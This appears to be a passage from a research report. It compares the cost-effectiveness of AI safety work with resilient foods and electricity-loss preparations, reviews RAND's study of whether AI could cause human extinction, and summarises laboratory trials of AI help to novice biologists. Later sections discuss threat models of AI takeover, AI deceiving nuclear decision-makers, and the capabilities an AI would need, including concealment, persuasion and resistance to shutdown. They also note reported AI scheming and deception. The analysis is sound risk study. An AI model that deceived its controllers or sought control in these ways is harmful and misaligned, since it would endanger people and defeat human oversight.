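|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of a full-scale war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
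| Years that the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's long-run potential that the war would destroy | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that the preparations would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of the preparations | $80 million | $40 million |
| Expected gain in long-run potential | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The model also includes smaller shocks that destroy about a tenth of the world's harvest, such as a regional nuclear war or extreme weather on several continents. Preparing for these shocks is worth about as much as preparing for nuclear war in the survey version, but only about a hundredth as much in Sandberg's version. Both versions subtract a little for moral hazard, since leaders might keep larger nuclear arsenals if they know a backup food plan exists.

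The comparison with AI uses a model that the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a research group, developed from work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. With average inputs, it works as follows:

1. AI is expected to destroy about 5.4% of humanity's long-run potential. Two-thirds of the weight goes to an estimate that multiplies total existential risk over the next century (16%) by AI's share of it (26%), and one-third to a direct estimate of 8%.
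2. About 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes, or 0.006% per added researcher.
3. The first researcher added achieves 1.4 times that average because of diminishing returns. Each one also draws others into the field, which multiplies the effect by 2.3 and brings it to about 0.019%.
4. Preventing 0.019% of a 5.4% loss preserves about 0.001% of humanity's potential, at a cost of $6 million for the researcher's whole career.

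Five hundred careers at $6 million each cost $3 billion, so the model estimates the value of one dollar added to $3 billion of other spending.

The model's published results come from a Monte Carlo simulation, so multiplying averages shows how the model works but doesn't reproduce them. The simulation treats each input as a range of possible values. Sandberg's range for the yearly chance of nuclear war, for example, is 0.02% to 1.5%. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the cost-effectiveness of both causes, and repeats this up to 32,000 times. The team's "confidence" is the simulated probability that resilient foods do more good per dollar than AI safety.

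| Money for resilient foods | Survey version: times as cost-effective as AI safety | Confidence | Sandberg's version: times as cost-effective as AI safety | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

Most of the drop from the first row to the last comes from logarithmic returns. A dollar added to a field after the first $1 million is worth 100 times as much as a dollar added after the first $100 million.

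### Preparing for the loss of electricity

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) used the same AI model to assess preparations for a long failure of electricity and industry. A solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack or a pandemic that kept people from work could each cause such a failure. Protecting the world's power grids against the first two would cost around $100 billion, so the paper considered a backup plan costing $30–50 million.

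About $5 million of this would pay for 10 shortwave radio stations that can transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers, all with backup power. These would put 80% of the world's people within a day's walk of a receiver. The rest would pay for government planning and for tested instructions for tasks such as treating water, making hand tools and converting cars so that animals can pull them.

One version of this model took its inputs from a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The people polled had just heard a talk on the subject. Sandberg again supplied the inputs for the other version.

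| Money for electricity preparations | Poll version: times as cost-effective as AI safety | Confidence | Sandberg's version: times as cost-effective as AI safety | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2021 | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Average over the whole programme | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| The last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

In Sandberg's version, the programme as a whole is on average a fifth as cost-effective as AI safety, yet there is a 76% chance that it does more good per dollar. To see how both can be true, suppose preparation always achieves 1 unit of good per dollar, while AI safety achieves 0.1 units three times out of four and 20 units the fourth time. Preparation does more good 75% of the time, but AI safety does about five times as much on average, so people who maximise expected value should prefer AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues consider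 probabilities like the 76% more robust than the averages, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can dominate an average.

The two versions also differ greatly on the value of preparation. The conference audience thought that a global loss of industry would destroy 16% of humanity's potential and that the preparations would prevent 40% of that loss. Sandberg's figures were 7% and 3%, and he also thought a global loss of industry less likely. On average, preparation is about 300 times as cost-effective in the poll version as in Sandberg's. The only conclusion they share is that the first few dollars would be well spent.

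In a 2019 draft, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total. The University of Alaska Fairbanks, Denkenberger's employer, repeated this in *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*, its announcement of the published paper. The team did not conclude from either comparison that AI safety gets too much money.

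### What reviewers found

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked three specialists to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. They rated it 40, 65 and 80 out of 100 overall. The lowest rating came from Alex Bates, who had worked in cost-effectiveness analysis for ten years. Bates (2023) thought the topic extremely important but concluded that this paper alone should not lead funders to move money from AI safety to resilient foods.

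Bates's most damaging objection concerns cost. He found it absurd that about $86 million of research and planning could prevent some 40% of the harm from a nuclear war. The budget appeared to leave out spreading the knowledge and supplying raw materials, and the model assumed that food distribution would survive the war. In their 2023 reply, Denkenberger and colleagues said their figures covered only work done before a disaster, but agreed that the cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the same protection cost ten times as much, the average advantage over AI safety would fall from a factor of 20 to 2 in the survey version and from a factor of 10 to 1 in Sandberg's.

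Bates also questioned the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If the money is spent on inventing a food, early spending may achieve nothing until the invention is complete. The team replied that early research and planning are cheap and make success more likely. That is plausible for writing emergency plans, but less so for building a pilot factory.

The survey is another weak point. It went to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, an organisation that works on resilient foods and could gain funding from a favourable result, and two of those four co-wrote the paper.

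An earlier version of the model, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), used seven replies, which put the average loss from nuclear war at 17% of humanity's potential. The published average is 42%. One extra reply of 100% would have raised the average only to about 27%, so some answers, or the way of averaging them, must also have changed. The 2018 version gave only about 60% confidence that the 100 millionth dollar would beat AI safety.

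Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war imply a loss of about 2% (0.1% ÷ 5%). Replacing Sandberg's 7% with 2% lowers the average advantage of resilient foods in his version from 10 to about 3.

Denkenberger and colleagues tested their conclusion by setting inputs to pessimistic values, at the 5th or 95th percentile of their ranges. They had to change three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's before the next dollar was better spent on AI safety than on food. Bates objected that the true values could lie outside those ranges. The test also didn't vary the AI inputs. If doubling AI safety work prevented 10% of bad outcomes instead of 3%, each new researcher led to five in total instead of 2.3, and a career cost $3 million instead of $6 million, AI safety would be about 14 times as cost-effective. All three values lie at the ends of the team's own ranges, and together they would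 reverse the average result in Sandberg's version without any change to the food inputs.

Bates also worried that resilient foods might look good only because the AI model made AI safety look bad. The team replied by citing Open Philanthropy's benchmark for the last dollar it expected to spend, $200 trillion per "world saved". At that rate, preserving 0.01% of humanity's potential costs $20 billion. In the AI model, the same gain costs between $10 million and $5 billion, so AI safety looks more cost-effective there than under the benchmark.

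An outside estimate is much less favourable to resilient foods. *Speedrun: Demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food* estimates that lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points through trial projects for producing these foods quickly would cost about $260 million, with a 70% chance that the true cost is between $2.2 million and $2.7 billion. In the survey version of Denkenberger's model, a comparable reduction costs between $50,000 and $50 million. The outside estimate is extremely rough and covers a different project, but it would make resilient foods about as cost-effective as AI safety, rather than many times more so.

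Finally, Bates objected to the lack of a discount rate, which would reduce the weight of future benefits. A discount rate would affect the comparison between the two causes less than the absolute value of either, because it would lower the value of saving the far future from both AI and famine.

### What has changed since 2022

Several inputs to the food model now need updating. The table shows roughly how much each update would change the result on its own.

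| Change | Effect on the advantage of resilient foods |
|---|---|
| Food work has already received $10 million, not $1 million | Next dollar's advantage falls to a tenth |
| AI safety receives $12 billion in total, not $3 billion | Rises fourfold |
| Advanced AI makes food preparations irrelevant after 2050 | Falls by two-thirds in Sandberg's version, little change in the survey version |
| Nuclear war is twice as likely | Doubles in Sandberg's version, rises by about half in the survey version |

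The figure of 400 for the next dollar applies to a field that had received almost nothing, and it falls with each grant. AI safety has also grown. Denkenberger and colleagues put its funding at about $10 million a year, with more than $1 billion pledged for later. Since then, one organisation, Kairos, has raised $50 million for two years of work on bringing people into the field, according to a notice alongside *2023 ALLFED marginal funding appeal*. The money came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That is $25 million a year, more than twice the earlier figure for the whole field. Total spending now seems likely to pass the $3 billion the model assumed.

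The time horizon matters because advanced AI would make food preparations useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology for surviving a famine. Sandberg's 75 years extend almost to 2100, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects wide agreement by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists.

The risk of nuclear war may also be higher than the model assumes. The survey version counts only a war between the US and Russia that starts by mistake, and neither version includes China. In its assessment, RAND expects nuclear risk to rise over the next decade.

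These changes partly cancel out, and none is as large as the uncertainty about what the preparations would cost and how much protection they would give. A trial of one or two foods could reduce that uncertainty for a few million dollars, which is a better reason to fund the next stage of the work than a ratio of 400.

### Why catastrophes can't be ranked one at a time

Both comparisons assess AI and the other hazard separately. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) showed why this can mislead even when the disasters are unrelated. A government can usually evaluate a bridge and a hospital one at a time because neither changes society's total wealth very much. Preventing a catastrophe changes it a lot, which affects how much people would pay to prevent another.

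In their model, people would give up a share *w* of their consumption in every future year to remove a threat. With a common assumption about how much people dislike risk, the benefit of removing the threat is

*B* = *w*/(1 − *w*).

The benefits of removing several threats add up, but people would pay less to remove them all than the sum of what they would pay to remove each one alone. Suppose people would give up half their consumption to remove either of two threats, so that the benefit, *B*, is 1 for each. Removing both has a benefit of 2, and people would give up 2/(1 + 2), or 67%, of their consumption for that, rather than 100%.

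Now suppose that removing each threat costs 40% of consumption. Each project looks worthwhile alone, since people would give up 50%. But once society has removed one threat, people would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to remove the other, which is less than it costs. The government should therefore remove only one threat, even though each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. To reach the right decision, it has to compare whole sets of projects.

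The effect can run the other way for extinction. In Thorstad's simple model, the future is worth *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the total risk of extinction per century. Suppose AI contributes 6 percentage points of risk in every century, engineered pandemics 2 and everything else 2. The future is then worth 10*v*, and permanently removing the pandemic risk raises this to 12.5*v*, a gain of 2.5*v*. If the AI risk is already gone, removing the pandemic risk raises the value from 25*v* to 50*v*, a gain of 25*v*.

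Preventing one extinction risk is worth more when people expect to solve the others, because humanity would then have longer to enjoy the benefit. Someone who expects AI safety to succeed therefore has more reason to work on preventing extinction from other causes than someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity whatever anyone does.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Funders can also divide effort by the stage at which a measure works. Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg proposed three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction is the chance that all three fail:

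*P*(extinction) = *P*(it starts) × *P*(it becomes global) × *P*(nobody survives).

If these chances are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and halving any one of the three reduces it to 0.05%. If a given sum buys the same proportional reduction in each layer, and returns diminish in the same way, it is best to spend equally on all three. Denkenberger and colleagues use this argument to support resilient foods. A US agency was due to spend $2 billion in 2021 alone on nuclear non-proliferation, which is all prevention, while resilience received very little.

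Equal spending is only a starting point, because the layers may not be equally easy to improve. The split also depends on the aim. For someone who counts only people alive today, prevention and response deserve much more of the money, because halving the chance of a war halves the expected deaths, while a refuge for a few thousand people barely reduces them. Resilient foods are unusual because they could both keep billions of people alive and protect civilisation.

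AI is harder to fit into this scheme. Multiplying the three chances works best when each layer of defence can still succeed after another has failed. A hostile AI system might search for shelters after getting past other defences, which a virus would not do, and it could disable several defences at once. Prevention is therefore more important for AI than for most other hazards, and food stores and remote shelters would help less against an AI takeover than against nuclear winter.

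### The case for concentrating on AI

The strongest argument for concentrating on AI is that it accounts for a large share of the risk and may soon change every other hazard. If advanced AI arrives within 15 years and goes well, people may gain much better vaccines, food technology and ways to verify arms treaties. If it goes badly enough, no other preparation will matter. In either case, other catastrophes would threaten the long-run future mainly during the few years before advanced AI arrives.

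Suppose the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 0.5% a year, or about 7% over 15 years. If 2% of such wars permanently ruined humanity's future, as Ord's figures imply, the risk of that happening over the 15 years would be about 0.14%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave extinction from AI this century a 3% chance, about 20 times the nuclear figure, and the superforecasters gave it 0.38%, nearly three times as high.

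Timing is another reason to prioritize AI safety. Researchers who want to influence how companies build advanced AI have to do so before it exists, while a food plan would be useful whenever a famine came. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a model to argue that funders should probably be spending more on AI safety now. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that food work is just as urgent because a nuclear war could happen tomorrow. But if advanced AI will arrive soon, there is a stronger case for AI safety work and a weaker one for food measures that would take decades to produce benefits.

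This argument holds only if the risk from AI is high and more money would reduce it. In Denkenberger and colleagues' model, doubling all AI safety work would prevent only 3% of the bad outcomes. If the expected loss from AI is 5.4% of humanity's potential, spending another $3 billion to double the work would preserve about 0.16% of that potential, which is less than their food programme would achieve for $40–80 million. If doubling the work prevented 30% of the bad outcomes, the gain would be 1.6%. Nobody has good evidence for either the 3% or the 30% figure, and a funder's estimate of this share can matter as much as the probability of catastrophe.

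### The case for spreading effort

Uncertainty about whether AI safety research works is a better reason to spread effort than uncertainty about how likely an AI catastrophe is. If much of the research turns out to be useless, a funder who has paid for nothing else will have achieved little. People who maximise expected value can accept that gamble, but governments and donors who want to be fairly sure of doing some good may not. Uncertainty about the likelihood of catastrophe is not in itself a good reason to spread effort, because a funder who gave equal weight to the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration would still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10%, which is very high.

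Neglect is a better reason to put some effort into other catastrophes. Even someone who thinks AI is by far the largest risk should expect to find a few cheap and useful projects elsewhere, because almost nobody has looked for them. This supports funding the first few million dollars of work on food, communications and recovery much more strongly than it supports funding the hundredth million.

The benefits to people alive today can also be enough to justify cheap projects. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that preparing for a loss of a tenth of the world's harvest would save lives at $0.20 to $400 each. For AI safety they estimate $16 to $12,000 per life, compared with $900 to $7,000 for the global health programmes that GiveWell assesses. The food and AI estimates depend on the same kind of guesses as the rest of their work, but they give people who don't accept longtermism a reason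 to fund both.

Spreading effort makes the most sense when one safeguard protects against many dangers. Survivors of a nuclear war need food whether a person or a faulty AI system started it. Backup radios would help after a solar storm or a cyberattack. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when it faces a threat to its survival. If so, work on survivable disasters could indirectly reduce AI risk, though by how much is unknown.

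General safeguards have limits too. *No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which regions would cope best with nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes, cyberattacks, solar storms and pandemics, and finds none that is resilient to all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need trade and international cooperation. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised systems help against several hazards, but some of these advantages conflict. A remote island can close its borders to a pandemic but may run short of fuel, medicines and spare parts if trade stops.

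## Through which technologies could AI cause a global catastrophe?

Software alone kills few people, so an AI system, or a person using one, would almost certainly have to act through another technology to kill hundreds of millions. These mediating technologies include pathogens, nuclear weapons, power grids and fleets of robots. Nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens existed long before advanced AI, and people could cause a catastrophe with either, even without AI.

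### Four ways AI could add to the danger

AI could speed up the invention of a dangerous technology, give more people access to it, operate it, or mislead the people who control it.

Faster invention increases the worst harm anyone can do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will help people create new and highly lethal pathogens. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* also lists better nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and space-based weapons. Governments can't inspect or ban a weapon nobody has thought of, so they would have to rely on general defences, such as detecting unfamiliar diseases and producing vaccines quickly.

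Wider access increases the number of people who can do harm. Suppose one person in a million would release a pandemic pathogen if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI gives the same skill to 10 million people, the expected number rises to 10. Language models can already gather and explain expert knowledge about deadly pathogens, though an explanation doesn't give a novice practical laboratory skills.

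AI could fly drones, run a chemical plant or, in the worst case, launch missiles. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), RAND warns that a single software update could one day put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI system. The obvious precaution is to keep AI from controlling the most dangerous machines, or to require a person's approval before it acts.

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without access to weapons by misleading the people who control them. If a general orders a missile launch because of a false report, the missile's locks will not prevent it, because they are designed to stop unauthorized launches. Protecting against such deception depends on checking the information through a separate channel.

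These routes require very different things of AI. A chatbot that only answers questions could widen access. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. An AI system would need far more autonomy to operate a weapon against its owners' wishes.

### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most systematic study of these technologies, the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to describe exactly how AI could kill every human being. They did not consider disasters that left survivors. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked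 only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but finding none would support it only weakly, because the team examined just three technologies: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate).

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it somehow launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The explosions could not directly hit everyone. Even if the warheads struck the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

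That conclusion applies to today's arsenals. Dr. Geist, a panellist quoted in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, agreed that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but thought a country could build an arsenal that might. Some researchers are less reassured about existing weapons. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) and Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) report on a study in The Lancet that names nuclear war as an unlikely extinction threat this century.

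Vermeer and colleagues considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and they thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attacker would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. They thought an attacker could probably make a pathogen that killed nearly everyone exposed to it, but would find it harder to reach communities that isolated themselves as soon as they heard about the pandemic.

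An AI system would have to find and kill these survivors after most of its own helpers had died. The RAND team judged that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team couldn't determine whether the scenario was likely, but couldn't rule it out. It also pictured people, rather than an autonomous AI system, overseeing the original attack, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

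Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

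The team called this "a true extinction threat" but were unsure what AI would contribute. An attacker would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose and effects from international monitors. People could attempt that without AI, so the case is stronger evidence that the gases are dangerous than that AI is.

The team also recognised that an attacker could combine several methods, in which case no single one would have to kill nearly everybody.

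### The four capabilities and how to watch for them

In all three cases, Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

1. It would need the objective of causing extinction, because none of the scenarios could happen by accident.
2. It would have to control key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to keep working without human maintainers, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed.
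4. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.

They expected the attempt to fail without all four. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already seen AI capable of scheming and deception.

The four capabilities also serve as indicators of risk, since extinction becomes more plausible as AI systems acquire them. Regulators could count how many power stations and chemical plants let AI systems issue commands, and check how much data centres rely on robots for maintenance. An AI system's objective is much harder to detect, especially if the system is good at deception. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly lists what AI would need before people could lose control of it, including better long-term planning, access to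 real-world systems and resistance to shutdown. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that AI systems can't yet cause a loss of control.

Vermeer distrusts forecasts of extinction as a guide to policy, so in its research agenda the team favours exploring how a threat could arise over predicting whether it will. The team could not say how likely the pathogen scenario was or what AI would add to a geoengineering plot, and these gaps suggest where to start.

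They also concluded that people would probably have time to respond to an extinction threat. This is convincing for geoengineering, where an attacker would have to make and release a huge quantity of gas before the worst warming arrived. It is less convincing for a pathogen released in many places at once, although isolated communities would still have time to close their borders. In both cases, billions of people could die before an effective response began, even if it came in time to prevent extinction.

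### What changes when the question is catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the path to extinction as a chain in which a hazardous use or failure of AI has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a catastrophe follows, and finally survival and recovery fail too. A global catastrophe short of extinction doesn't need that final step, so most of what Vermeer and colleagues found reassuring doesn't apply to it.

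| Capability needed for extinction | Needed for a catastrophe with survivors? |
|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | No. A mistake, a war or a terrorist attack is enough |
| Control of key physical systems | Not if AI misleads the people in control, or helps people who have their own weapons |
| Survival without human maintainers | No. The AI system can stop working when the power fails |
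| Persuasion and concealment | Sometimes. An honest error or open use in a war needs neither |

The first and third capabilities are no longer needed. The second and fourth become alternatives, because a system could either deceive a president or control the missiles itself. If a person uses AI as a tool, the AI may need none of the four.

A pathogen could cause a global catastrophe much more easily than it could cause extinction. A disease that infected half of humanity and killed a fifth of those infected would cause 800 million deaths, even if remote islands escaped. Geoengineering could also do catastrophic damage with less gas than extinction would require, but it would still take a large industrial project, which inspectors would have a good chance of finding.

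Including catastrophes short of extinction changes the assessment of nuclear weapons most. RAND's team dismissed them as a route to extinction because some people would survive. But survivors of the attacks could face years of darkened skies and failed harvests, and most of them could starve, according to the estimate that Denkenberger and colleagues used. A war can also start within minutes of a false warning, so the conclusion that people would have time to respond to an extinction threat does not apply to this kind of catastrophe.

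### How AI could lead to nuclear war

Vermeer and colleagues considered three routes to nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. AI could deceive the people with authority over the weapons. Or AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons, most likely through computer networks, if safeguards were weak.

ABC News quotes their conclusion that "at present" AI could not bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in command and control systems. Those safeguards could weaken if governments let AI into the decision chain. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that an AI system trained on peacetime data may fail in a crisis. Nobody has data from a nuclear war between modern powers to train or test such a system.

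Deception can be "soft", such as messages that convince leaders that an enemy is bent on war, or "hard", such as falsified radar signals. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could have a similar effect without any intent to deceive. It could reinforce blind spots in people's judgement, speed up each side's reactions, and flood leaders with more information than they can absorb in a crisis. Strict controls on who can launch a missile don't help if the person with that authority has a false picture of the situation.

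In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers, the military analyst Peter W. Singer predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. He thinks researchers are fixated on the fear that AI will launch the weapons and neglect more realistic threats. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which a machine takes over a missile base, but it applies much less to Slovic and Lin's argument, in which people make the decision and AI makes it worse.

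AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war through non-nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* considers two scenarios. An incident between conventionally armed autonomous weapons could escalate, or a country badly outmatched by such weapons could be tempted to use its nuclear ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that an AI arms race between two nuclear powers could turn military and make a first strike more likely, particularly if one gained better access to the other's secrets.

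Even a small effect of this kind could lead to many deaths. Suppose AI raised the chance of a full-scale nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.6% a year. The chance of such a war over 15 years would rise from about 7.2% to 8.6%. If the war killed two billion people, that increase would add about 28 million expected deaths. None of these deaths would count under RAND's extinction test, because the war would leave survivors.

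### Could AI take control first and kill later?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of existential risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the RAND study applied the wrong standard, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The same ratio worldwide today would mean about a million deaths, far below the usual threshold for a global catastrophe of 10% of humanity.

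An AI system that had taken control could cause extinction at any speed and by any means. It could order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext. The need for RAND's four capabilities therefore offers less protection than it seems to. An AI system would not need to know how to run its own power stations before it attacked, because it could have people build automated ones after they surrendered. Scattered communities would also be less safe if the system had centuries to look for them.

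However, the Rotterdam comparison leaves out most of what made the surrender possible. The German army had already invaded and had soldiers to occupy the country and enforce orders. An AI system would need people or robots for that. The Observatory answers that it could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them. Both are real possibilities, but each needs its own evidence, and hired workers might stop cooperating once they understood what they were working for. The Dutch also lost control only temporarily. The occupation ended in 1945, partly because other countries kept fighting, and a worldwide takeover would leave no such allies.

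The Observatory's other main objection is that a system much more intelligent than people would not be limited to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly points out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

One reader commented on the Observatory's essay that even a superhuman system would have only a limited set of tools, so critics should describe at least one strategy that RAND missed. Without an example, it is hard to judge how likely such a strategy is or what to do about it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns, has admitted that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". New weapons would still need materials, energy and somebody or something to build them, which gives defenders some chance to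 notice.

But even without an example, RAND's broader conclusion doesn't follow from its study. Studying three technologies can show that extinction by those three would be very hard, but not that it would be very hard for a system that might invent a fourth. The same reader defended the study as deliberately limited in scope, and it holds up well within that scope. Vermeer's statement that it would be very hard for AI to "get rid of us all" goes further than the three cases allow.

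The dispute matters for policy because Vermeer uses the study to argue against shutting down AI development. He thinks people should not give up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The Observatory objects to what it calls a "wait and see" approach because people may already have lost control by the time the danger is certain. Vermeer's argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause, which would delay the benefits of AI but not necessarily forfeit them.

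### Securing the technologies themselves

Both sides have reason to make the technologies through which AI could cause a catastrophe harder to misuse. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Each measure would help whether the attacker was a person, a state or an AI system, so governments can act without first settling which is most likely.

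Suppose that over the next decade there is a 2% chance that people will cause a catastrophe with a pathogen without using AI, a 2% chance that they will do so with AI's help, and a 1% chance that an AI system will do so by itself. If these are separate events, making AI perfectly safe would remove about 3 percentage points of risk. Better detection and faster vaccines that prevented half of these catastrophes would remove about 2.5 points. If it turned out that AI added no risk, better detection and vaccines would still remove 1 point, while making AI safe would remove none.

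For nuclear weapons, a first step is to keep AI out of launch decisions. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on this for China and the United States. Chatham House proposes extending the agreement to every nuclear-armed state, or having leaders make the promise individually if they can't agree on a joint statement. Such promises cover only one of RAND's three routes and would not stop an AI system from giving a leader bad analysis. Giving leaders more time to decide would help with that, and with false alarms caused by faulty sensors or human hackers.

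RAND judges that existing security practices for computer-controlled machines could reduce the risk from robots in most settings, if manufacturers applied them properly. Robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run advanced AI on their own computers would need extra protection, because one flaw could affect all of them at once.

An attacker can respond to these defences by switching to whichever technology is least protected. Securing missiles does little to prevent an attack with pathogens, and a capable AI system could look for gaps much faster than inspectors can close them. The same system might also attack the software that many safeguards run on. Physical barriers, such as a switch that only a person can turn or a warhead stored apart from its missile, are harder to defeat from a computer network, but they offer less protection against an AI system that persuades the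 person who controls them.

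## How far does AI already add to biological, cyber and nuclear danger?

AI already helps people find and exploit flaws in software. In biology, it makes novices much better at computer-based tasks, but the largest trial found that AI models from mid-2025 helped them little in the laboratory. Nobody has measured AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war, and most claims about it rest on reasoning about how leaders would behave in a crisis.

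### Laboratory trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices make a virus. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that lacked the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

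Participants had five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The researchers supplied the materials but no instructions. The main outcome was whether participants completed the middle three tasks, which resemble the central steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

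Other results slightly favour AI. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. When the researchers combined the five tasks, AI appeared to raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even if they didn't finish. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

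The trial is weak evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer, and people may also have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, particularly if novices get access to tools that automate laboratory work. But participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project, so the 5.2% is not an estimate of how many novices could make a weapon with AI.

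*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares this trial with others on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table shows some of the trials on biological weapons.

| People tested | Type of work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 teams (2024) | Playing the part of attackers | No significant effect |
| 8 people (2025) | Laboratory | No evidence of an effect |
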